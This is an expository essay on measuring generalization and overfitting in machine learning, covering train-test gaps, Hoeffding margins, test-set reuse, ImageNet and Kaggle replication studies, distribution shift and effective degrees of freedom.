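# Measuring Generalization and Overfitting Across Models and Data Sets

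## What overfitting is, and what a common measure would need

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by adjusting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, is useful to the extent that it also gives right answers for new cases. Researchers call this generalization. A model overfits when it matches particulars of its examples, including accidents and errors, and does worse on new cases as a result. Measuring generalization and overfitting is mostly arithmetic for one model on one task, but it is much harder across different kinds of models and data sets, and no single number has yet worked for all of them.

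*Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students who prepare for an exam with old exam papers. One memorizes every answer. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90% right. The first student easily scores higher if the exam reuses old questions, but may have no answers if the questions are new, while the second still gets about 90%.

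### Training error, test error and the gap

A model learns from training data, which are examples that usually pair an input with the right answer. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters (in a neural network, mostly "weights") and a fixed architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an answer. A loss function sets the penalty for each answer. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training changes the parameters to lower the average loss on the training data. Test data are examples that the developer holds back from training and uses only to check the result.

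All of this assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Without this assumption or a substitute for it, success on one set of examples gives no reason to expect success on another. When the sources differ, the difference is called distribution shift.

For a model *f*, a source of examples *D* and a loss ℓ, the true error is the average loss over everything the source could produce:

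$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The training error is the average over the *n* training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The generalization gap is $R(f) - \hat{R}(f)$. Nobody has the whole source needed to compute $R$ exactly, so in practice the test error takes its place.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a buyer at the Groningen market who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its color and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version with invented numbers, the buyer tastes 20 mangoes and settles on the rule that a mango is good if its softness lies between 0.4 and 0.8, except between 0.55 and 0.60, where the sample happened to contain two mangoes, both bad. The rule gets 1 of the 20 wrong, a training error of 5%. On 200 more mangoes from the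 same stalls, it gets 36 wrong, a test error of 18%. The test error is the estimate of the true error, so the estimated gap between true and training error is 13 percentage points.

The 18% test error is an unbiased estimate because the buyer fixed the rule before seeing those 200 mangoes, while the 5% training error is biased because the buyer chose the rule to suit those 20. A different set of 200 mangoes would typically change the test error by about 3 points. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cautions against treating test error minus training error as the true gap, because that difference can hide noise in the test set, reuse of the test set and distribution shift.

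The vocabulary is less settled than the formulas. *Generalization* reverses the gap, defining it as training error minus true error, and Sterkenburg and colleagues take the absolute value. The term "generalization error" is even less consistent. Hsu (2020) points out in *Discussion on generalization and margins* that some people use it to mean the test error and others the gap.

### Three curves through five points

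A model can also fail by being too simple. Suppose a quantity *y* equals *x*, but each reading of it is independently off by 1, up or down with equal probability. Readings at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 come out as 1, 0, 3, 2 and 5. The table below shows three least-squares fits to these readings, with squared distance as the loss. The last column gives the expected average loss on new readings at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, with new random errors.

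| Fitted curve | Training error | Expected error on new readings |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line (1 parameter) | 2.96 | 2.29 |
| Sloped straight line (2 parameters) | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial (5 parameters) | 0 | 2.39 |

The flat line underfits. It misses the slope, so it does badly on both old and new readings, though slightly less badly on the new ones, which lie nearer the middle. The fourth-degree polynomial passes through all five points, as a polynomial of degree *K* − 1 always can for *K* points with different *x*; *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the formula. Fitting the training data with zero error is called interpolation. It works badly here because the curve has to bend sharply to fit every coin toss, and on new readings it does worse than the flat line. No curve can average an error below 1 on new readings, because the coin tosses alone contribute that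 much.

Textbooks usually explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If we repeated the whole exercise many times with new coin tosses, bias would be the distance between the average of the fitted curves and the truth, and variance would be how much the curves scatter around their own average. For squared loss, the expected error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise (Neal, 2019, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*). At *x* = 0.5 the flat line has a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 0.2. The sloped line and the fourth-degree polynomial both have no bias, but their variances are about 0.43 and 1.62, so the sloped line has the lowest expected error of the three. Many cases like this give the U-shaped curve of the textbooks, in which test error first falls and then rises as models become more flexible. Neal objects that the decomposition does not prove the trade-off,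 because nothing in the sum forces one term to rise when another falls. With very flexible models, test error can also start to fall again past the point of interpolation, a pattern that Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call by its usual name, double descent.

### Three things people mean by "overfitting"

The polynomial overfits under any definition. In other cases the answer depends on the definition, which writers often don't state. Formánek (2025), in *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, collects six meanings from statistics and machine learning, some about a model and some about the method that produced it. Most of the disagreements that matter for measurement are about the following three.

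Overfitting most commonly means a large gap between training and test error. By this standard the mango rule overfits, since its gap is 13 points. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) observes that research papers tend to treat overfitting as a yes-or-no property, although some gap is normal and the literature sets no size at which it becomes overfitting. The gap also doesn't measure how high the errors are, so a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time on both training and test data has no gap.

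Neal describes a different situation, in which one model fits the training data better than another but has the higher true error. Overfitting in this sense is relative to another model, usually a simpler one. Without its exception for softness between 0.55 and 0.60, the mango rule gets 3 of the 20 training mangoes wrong (15%). Suppose this simpler rule gets only 28 of the 200 test mangoes wrong (14%). Then the exception adds two right answers in training but eight errors in testing. Identifying this kind of overfitting requires a second model and a way to decide which of the two is simpler. HLRS's *What is overfitting?* (2021), an abstract from a German computing center, says that the measure of simplicity is "usually in the eye of the beholder."

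The remaining sense concerns dependence on individual examples, which most of the literature now calls memorization. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) starts from the fact that large data sets inevitably contain outliers and wrongly labeled examples. No general pattern would give the "right" answers for these, so a model that fits the data almost perfectly must have memorized them. One formal definition appears in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023) ("SoK", systematization of knowledge, is a type of survey in computer security). For a training example *i*, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it compares two probabilities:

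$$\text{mem}(i) = P[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training with } i] - P[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training without } i]$$

A value near 1 means that the model gets this example right only because the example was in its training data. The five readings show the same kind of dependence. If the reading at *x* = 4 is left out, the third-degree polynomial through the other four predicts −11 there, where the reading was 5. The straight line's prediction changes much less, from 4.2 to 3.0.

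Some researchers used to equate memorization with the generalization gap. According to *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), that definition now looks dated, partly because the gap is an average and cannot show which examples a model has memorized.

A model can overfit in one sense and not in another. Suppose a more elaborate mango classifier makes no training errors and gets 9% of test mangoes wrong, while every simpler rule tried so far gets at least 14% wrong. The elaborate classifier has a gap of 9 points between training and test error, but it is still the one to use. *Generalization* makes the same point about deep learning, where the best models often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and says that overfitting in the sense of having such a gap is "not always a bad thing."

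Suppose the 20 training mangoes include one mango of a rare variety that stays hard when ripe. A model that calls it good has memorized it, since without that mango in the training set the model would have called all hard mangoes bad. Having memorized it, the model labels the next mango of this variety correctly, so dependence on one example can lower the test error. Whether it does depends on the example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorizing too many noisy examples can cause overfitting in the ordinary sense.

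*SoK: Unintended Interactions* includes a small demonstration on synthetic data, using a network with two layers of ten units each. Moving the two classes of training points close to the boundary between them, while leaving the test classes well apart, produced high memorization and no generalization gap. The opposite case, a gap with no memorization, is less convincing because it came from adding noise only to the test points, so that some crossed the boundary. This is distribution shift, which would have hurt even a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly.

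The term "overfitting" is most confusing in the phrase "benign overfitting", which refers to models that interpolate noisy data and still predict well. Formánek warns that the phrase contradicts the older meanings of overfitting, which all involved harm, and Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" for that reason. The HLRS abstract suggests that the phenomenon is puzzling only to someone who has the comparative sense in mind and so expects simpler models to generalize better. "Overfitting" can also mean that developers have tuned a model too closely to a test set by reusing it, which Roelofs studies in *Measuring Generalization and Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

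### Four requirements for a common measure

Because overfitting has so many meanings, one might hope for a method-independent measure, a number that anyone could compute for any kind of model on any data set and that would mean the same thing each time. Such a measure would have to meet four requirements.

1. It is defined for every kind of model. A neural network has weights. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a nearest-neighbor classifier just stores the training data and copies the answer of the most similar example. Anything that refers to weights leaves the last two out, much as miles per gallon leaves out the bicycle.

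2. It depends on what the model does, not on how its weights are written. Two weights in a row, 2 and 3, multiply an input by 6. So do 1 and 6, or 0.01 and 600. Changing the weights of a network without changing any of its outputs is a reparameterization, and a measure that reacts to it is measuring notation. A recipe in grams and the same recipe in ounces contain different numbers and make the same cake. Switching to a shorter description is no way out, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the length of a description depends on the code that one chooses to write it in.

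3. It tracks performance on unseen data when the architecture, the training method or the data change. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is a decent predictor of reading ability, because both go up with age. Among adults it is worthless. A quantity may likewise follow test error closely in a family of similar networks, only because something else moves both, and lose the connection as soon as somebody changes the family.

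4. Its values can be compared across data sets. Marks from two schools that set their own exams are hard to compare, and data sets are exams of unknown difficulty. Blind guessing is wrong half the time when there are two equally common answers and 90% of the time when there are ten. Some data are noisier, too. If one mango in eight is bad for reasons that neither color nor softness reveals, a test error of 14% is close to perfect, whereas on clean data it may be poor.

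It is easy to meet one or two of the requirements at a time. A measure that gave every model the same number would be defined everywhere and would not depend on how the weights are written, but it would be useless because it tracks nothing. Error on held-out data tracks performance on unseen data almost by construction, provided that the held-out data are fresh and come from the right source.

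## Held-out tests and the gap between training and test error

A held-out test needs only a model's answers, so test error meets the first two requirements. The margin of error for test error also has the same formula for every model.

### The margin of error

Suppose a developer finishes training a classifier and only then draws *n* test examples from the source. For this one fixed classifier, each example works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R$, the true error. The test error is the share of tosses that landed on "wrong". Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far such a share is likely to stray from $R$:

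$$P(|R_{\text{test}} - R| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 test examples, *t* is 0.0136, so the test error should lie within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. With 100 examples the margin is 13.6 points, and with a million it is 0.14. The margin does not depend on the number of parameters, the architecture or the training method. The inequality allows for the worst case, so the real margin is often smaller. For a classifier with a true error near 5%, it is about 0.4 points with 10,000 examples.

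The guarantee holds only if the test examples are independent draws from the source that matters, the loss has a limited range, and nobody has used the test examples to choose the model. The second condition excludes log loss, which is infinite when a model gives the right answer a probability of zero. As Schmidt (2023) explains in *Testing for Overfitting*, the inequality is not useful for training error because training chooses the model using the examples on which that error is measured.

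Testing many models on the same test set does little harm if the developer fixes them all in advance. The 95% margin that covers every model at once grows from 1.4 points for one model to 2.3 for 1,000 and 3.0 for a million. These margins are no longer guaranteed if the developer chooses each new model based on the scores of earlier ones.

Suppose a website scores submissions against a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of answers chosen by coin toss, and each scores slightly above or below 50% by luck. The contestant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 lists by majority vote. The combined list scores about 60%, although the contestant would get about 50% on new questions. This ten-point error is about seven times the Hoeffding margin. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes that competitions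 guard against this by publishing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best.

### What the gap leaves out

Held-out data are also used to compute the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error, and many papers report the gap as if it were the measure of generalization. Here are four invented models for a task with ten equally common classes.

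| Model | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer every time | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Small linear classifier | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Large neural network | 0% | 8% | 8 points |
| Lookup table that guesses on anything new | 0% | 90% | 90 points |

The first model has learned nothing, yet it has the smallest gap. The network's gap is four times the linear classifier's, but its test error is about a third as large. For any model that interpolates, the gap equals the test error, so it adds no information. The gap is still useful for deciding what to try next, since a large one suggests that more data might help, but it is not a sound way to rank these models.

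The gap between training and test performance also depends on the loss. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose the network in the table gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever class it picks, and 0.05 to the right class when it picks a wrong one. Its log loss is 0.11 on the training data and 0.34 on the test data, a gap of 0.23. Suppose more training then changes these probabilities to 0.999 and 0.0001 without changing any of the network's answers. The gap in error is still 8 points, but the gap in log loss has risen to 0.74. The extra training therefore looks like overfitting when measured by log loss, but not when measured by error.

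The number of classes matters too. The lookup table's gap is 90 points with ten classes, 50 points with two and 99.9 points with a thousand, though it fails to generalize just as completely each time. Cohen's kappa is one common repair. It rescales accuracy so that chance scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_0 - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_0$ is the accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance. An accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.2 with two equally common classes and about 0.6 with a hundred.

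Chance is only part of a data set's difficulty, however. If some labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier has a kappa below 1, and usually nobody knows how far below. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking*, combined kappa with error rates, noise in the images and unseen classes, and compared two families of pretrained image models, CLIP and EfficientNet. On the part of their measure that reflects error, EfficientNet did better on one data set and CLIP on the other. CLIP's lead was at most 0.005, so it may mean very little, but a measure that was comparable across data sets should make clear whether such a difference matters.

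### New test sets for old benchmarks

A benchmark is a public data set with a fixed test set on which researchers compare models. For years, machine learning researchers relied on benchmarks and reused their test sets, which is the situation the coin-tossing contestant exploits. They worried most about two image collections, CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images.

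Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. They took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the ImageNet ones. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the photographs that showed a given class, as ImageNet's creators had done. Then they tested models spanning a decade on the old and new images.

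| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on new test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. The first is chance, which accounts for about 1 point at 95% confidence with 10,000 images. The second is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old test set had inflated the scores. The third is the distribution gap, the drop caused by differences between the old and new data sources.

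Recht and colleagues argued that the distribution gap was the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The latest models lost the least, but if years of tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most, because they had had the most opportunity to adapt. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also made two easier ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, by favoring those that more workers had picked. On the easiest one, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. Accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and easiest of the three new ImageNet test sets, as much as between the weakest and strongest neural networks designed after AlexNet.

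The study could not rule out a fixed penalty that affects all models equally. I think the slopes of 1.7 and 1.1 are weaker evidence than they look.

 They follow from a harder test set alone. In an illustration by Recht and colleagues, each model has a skill *s* and the difficulty of images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

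where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ rises, the number in the brackets falls by the same amount for every model. A fall of 0.5 takes one model from 90% to 78% and another from 95% to 87%, so a difference of 5 points on the old test set becomes 9 points on the new one. Some adaptivity could hide behind a slope like that.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), a reply published the next year, found that the new ImageNet test set was indeed harder and explained why. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new sets on the share of workers who picked each photograph, but about ten workers had judged each one, so the shares were noisy. Flickr's raw photographs are worse on average than the ones that made it into ImageNet, and a Flickr photograph with a high share had often got it by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare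 this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones by tossing each coin ten times, since a few fair coins will land heads every time.

In Engstrom and colleagues' simplest model of the process, with illustrative numbers, ten workers per photograph produce a test set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%. When they had 40 workers judge each photograph, workers picked the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the original study had found the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for the noise, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the corrected results no longer supported the finding that later models gained more on new images than on old ones. The remaining drop could be due to adaptivity, a real difference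 between the sources, or noise they did not model.

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, by Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, checks for overfitting without collecting new data. The method slightly alters the original test images so that a model makes more mistakes, then reweights the results to estimate the same true error. A large difference between this estimate and the ordinary test error would show that the model depends on the test set. The check found no such difference for two well-known ImageNet networks, but when applied to the training images it detected dependence with near certainty. It can therefore detect heavy dependence, though it might miss slight dependence.

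### Kaggle and smaller test sets

Competitions on the website Kaggle separate adaptivity from distribution shift more cleanly. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. Contestants can adapt only to the public part, so the difference between the two scores estimates the adaptivity gap.

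*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private test scores was within 2 points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive. One competition showed no visible overfitting after 35,247 submissions. The top 10% of submissions were the most likely to be overfitted, and their public scores were about 1 point too high in one of the four largest competitions. Five competitions had larger average differences. One of these did not split its data randomly, three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

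There were more small discrepancies than chance alone would produce. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial difference is detectable, so this result is compatible with overfitting that is present everywhere but almost never serious.

Later work mostly adds cases where the test set is small or the competition unusual. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a check on a leaderboard for search engines. The top entry on 5,793 public queries would rank third or fourth, on average, on 45 private ones, but a ranking from so few queries is very noisy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, but its examples are the competitions where the public and private scores differ most, which are little evidence about the typical one. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a more worrying example,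 the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles. By 2024 its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. Even if all the entries had been fixed in advance, the Hoeffding margin that holds for all of them at once would be 25 percentage points.

None of this gives a margin of error for any particular published model. *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis* points out that safe ways of reusing a test set do not help if nobody can verify that a model's inventors followed them and did not borrow from earlier models tuned on the test set. The reassurance from ImageNet and Kaggle is empirical, so it does not automatically extend to a new benchmark with 100 questions.

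### Rankings hold better than scores

In the ImageNet replication, every score changed but the ranking stayed almost the same. Moritz Hardt, co-author of both *The Ladder* and the Kaggle study, bases his account of benchmarks on this contrast. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces his new book on the subject, and an essay at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, gives the main argument. Statistical theory called for locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet. Benchmarks therefore "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Hardt argues that they worked because researchers mostly needed to know which model was better, and rankings replicate even when accuracies don't.

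The most demanding test of this is *ImageNot* (2024), a data set of noisy web material designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise be as unlike it as possible. The main architectures of the ImageNet era, trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Arithmetic accounts for part of this. Suppose two models take the same 10,000-question test and score 92% and 91%. Their separate Hoeffding margins of 1.4 points overlap. But if they disagree on only 400 questions, of which the first gets 250 right and the second 150, the margin on the difference is about 0.4 points, and the first model is clearly better. Questions that are hard for both models, or wrongly labeled in a way that hurts both, cancel out in the comparison. In the skill-and-difficulty illustration above, changing the difficulty changes every score but never the order.

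Rankings mean little when the best models are nearly perfect. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the accuracy of current methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as about 99.87%. That is about 13 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 digits, and a model with 15 is not meaningfully worse. Hardt thinks rankings are less stable for language models, because their developers train them on vast amounts of web text and one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another (contamination is the extreme case). When a benchmark averages rankings over many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also reorder the strongest ones.

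Even a stable ranking does not meet the fourth requirement. It shows which of two models does better on a data set, but not how good either one is or how either compares with a model for another task.

### Test accuracy under distribution shift

According to *train test split* (2025), Recht concludes from the replications that overfitting a test set is incredibly hard but that benchmarks cannot predict how a model will do on new data. The post argues that the second claim goes too far, since a test set built to mirror the setting where a model will be used is often an excellent predictor. Some evidence supports a position between these two.

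In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks, nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, and tested each on held-out data from the training source and on data from a different source. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and plotted one against the other. For many pairs of sources, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

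| Training source | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new sites | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 0.536 |
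| CIFAR-10 | Same images with uniform random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. No result in this section comes closer to meeting the third requirement, since the relationship holds across changes of architecture and training method. Accuracy still tends to be lower on the new source, because the line usually lies below the diagonal. Each pair of sources also has its own line, so several models must be tested on labeled data from the new source before the line can be used to predict the accuracy of others.

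Miller and colleagues prove that such lines occur in a simple setting. Two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds of points in *d* dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centers in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

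with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whichever direction a classifier relies on, so the move hardly affects any of them. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87%, and one with 80% falls to 72%.

The proof requires a shift that is unrelated to the models, which suggests that the line can break when pretraining on other data gives a model information about the shift. This may be why pretrained models followed a different line on the wildlife photographs. The fit also depends on the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues replaced uniform noise on CIFAR-10 with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The clearest failure they found was on slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models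 with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new one.

In some cases, the line relating accuracy on the original source to accuracy on a shifted one can even slope downward, so that better accuracy on the first goes with worse accuracy on the second. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model that fits wrong labels has to rely on features that carry no real signal. This may reduce its accuracy only slightly where those features behave as they did in training, but a lot where they don't. Training data for real applications often have both wrong labels and irrelevant features, so high test accuracy is a reason to expect good performance elsewhere only after someone has checked the slope.

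### Recht's objection to the word

Recht has since questioned the idea of overfitting itself because it has no settled definition. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) makes the same objection to the bias-variance trade-off as Neal does. The trade-off also depends on model complexity, which has no agreed measure, so the warning that complex models overfit has no clear meaning.

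A reader in the Tildes discussion of *overfitting to theories of overfitting* replied that the trade-off is false as a law but still useful as a rule of thumb, which concedes most of the argument. A better reply is that some senses of "overfitting" don't depend on complexity. The most common one, a large gap between training and test error, needs only a threshold, which HLRS leaves to the modeler. Recht's own work with Roelofs provides an even better example, the adaptivity gap. Because it has an exact definition, they could look for it in 120 competitions, and they reported that it was small.

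His objection does hold against the comparative sense, in which a model overfits if a simpler one would have done as well or better. KDnuggets' *Understanding overfitting* (2017) quotes the statistician Douglas Hawkins for a version of this definition, then shows the difficulty with the formulas *ax* and *ax*². Both have one adjustable parameter, so they are equally complex by parameter count, though most people would call the second more complex.

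## Counting parameters, raw and effective

Whether a model overfits compared with a simpler one depends on what "simpler" means. In regression, it has traditionally meant having fewer parameters, and classical methods for choosing a model add a penalty for each parameter.

### A price for each parameter

Suppose a least-squares regression with *p* weights fits *n* readings whose random errors have variance σ². By fitting noise, each weight lowers the total squared error on the training readings by σ² on average. It also raises the total on new readings at the same inputs by σ² on average, because their noise is different. The training total therefore understates the total error on new readings by an average of 2σ²*p*. Mallows proposed in 1973 adding this amount to each model's training total and choosing the model with the lowest result, as *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian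 and Hastie, 2013) explains.

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, charges the same price for any model that gives a probability for its data. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, write it as

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2p$$

where *L* is the highest probability that the model can give to the training data by adjusting its parameters. Lower is better. If the noise follows a bell curve of known variance, AIC and Mallows's correction rank regressions identically.

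The five readings 1, 0, 3, 2 and 5 at *x* = 0 to 4 had errors of plus or minus 1, so σ² = 1.

| Fitted curve | Total squared training error | Parameters | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 14.8 | 1 | 16.8 |
| Sloped straight line | 4.8 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | 5 | 10.0 |

The sloped line scores best, as it should. The polynomial's corrected total is 2 per reading, equal to its expected error on new readings at the same five positions. Halfway between those positions, its expected error is 2.39. Mallows's correction accounts only for new noise at old inputs, which becomes an important limit once models interpolate.

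Outside regression it is often unclear what to count. A decision tree with eight leaves stores eight predictions and has seven splits, each comparing one input variable with a threshold. We could count 8, 15 or 22 parameters, depending on whether we include the thresholds and the choices of variable. A nearest-neighbor classifier has either no fitted parameters or the entire training set as its parameters. In a neural network, two weights in a row, 2 and 3, can have the same effect as a single weight of 6, so the raw count can change when the behavior does not. Penalizing large weights in a regression leaves the number of weights unchanged but makes the model less free to follow the data. Measures of what a whole family of models could fit, such as the VC dimension, also miss this effect of the penalty.

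### Counting influence instead of weights

Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. For training example *i*,

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H_{ij}\, y_j$$

where the weights $H_{ij}$ do not depend on the labels. Statisticians call the table of weights *H* the smoothing matrix or hat matrix. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the influence of an example's own label on its own prediction, and the sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, is the method's effective degrees of freedom, or effective number of parameters. For ordinary least squares with *p* independent inputs, the trace is exactly *p*.

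Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. Take three weights and λ = 1. The squared singular values of the input data measure how far the data spread along three perpendicular directions; suppose they are 10, 1 and 0.1. Ridge regression keeps a fraction $d^2/(d^2+\lambda)$ of the least-squares fit along a direction with squared singular value $d^2$, so the trace is

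$$\frac{10}{11} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5$$

The three weights count as 1.5 effective parameters. The data constrain the first direction strongly, so the penalty hardly affects it, but they constrain the last very weakly, so the penalty nearly removes it.

A 5-nearest-neighbors model averages the labels of the five closest training examples. Each training example is its own closest neighbor, so it has a weight of 1/5 in its own prediction. With 100 training examples, the trace is 100 × 1/5 = 20. A tree that sorts the same 100 examples into 20 leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf also has a trace of 20, provided its splits were chosen without using the labels. The trace gives comparable numbers for ridge regression, nearest neighbors and this tree, which the raw parameter count does not.

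Real trees choose their questions by looking at the labels, and the trace doesn't count the degrees of freedom that this search adds. The same problem affects boosting, which builds a model by adding many small corrections, one after another. A trace formula for boosting had treated it as a fixed weighted sum. *Comment* (Hastie, 2008) compared the formula with the true degrees of freedom in two examples, one of them a prostate cancer data set with 67 observations, and found that the formula's result was always too low, often by a wide margin. The reply, *Rejoinder* (2008), conceded that the formula ignores the degrees of freedom added by searching for the best variable.

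For methods that search, there is a more general definition. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) credits it to Bradley Efron and, in an extended form, to Ye:

$$\text{df} = \frac{\text{Cov}(y_1, \hat{y}_1) + \dots + \text{Cov}(y_n, \hat{y}_n)}{\sigma^2}$$

The covariance measures how much each prediction moves with the noise in its own label when we refit the model to labels with new noise. When each prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the labels, it reduces to the trace. For other models, we can estimate it simply by changing labels, refitting the model and measuring how far the predictions move. Zhou and Landsittel did this for small neural networks with yes-or-no outcomes. They flipped a few labels, retrained, and repeated until they had flipped every label once. With 200 observations and 20 flips at a time, one pass takes ten trainings, and they averaged over many passes. They compared the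 results with an AIC-based estimate, calculated by subtracting the model's log-likelihood on data left out of training from its log-likelihood on the training data. The two estimates agreed only when the network adequately described the process that generated the data.

### A count of 5,630 for one number

The covariance definition works for any method, but the result need not resemble a parameter count. Janson and colleagues consider two readings, each with a true value of 10,000 and noise of variance 1. The method may predict a nonzero value for only one, so it keeps the larger reading and predicts 0 for the other. In 100,000 simulations its effective degrees of freedom came to about 5,630, though one would expect between 1 and 2, since the method estimates one number and chooses between two places to put it.

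The reason is that a tiny change in the noise can swap the two predictions, turning 10,000 into 0 and 0 into 10,000, so the predictions vary enormously with noise that hardly varies. As a measure of how much training error understates error on new readings, 5,630 is correct, since the total squared error is about 11,300 higher on average for new readings than for the training readings. But both totals are about 100 million, so the difference is about a hundredth of a percent.

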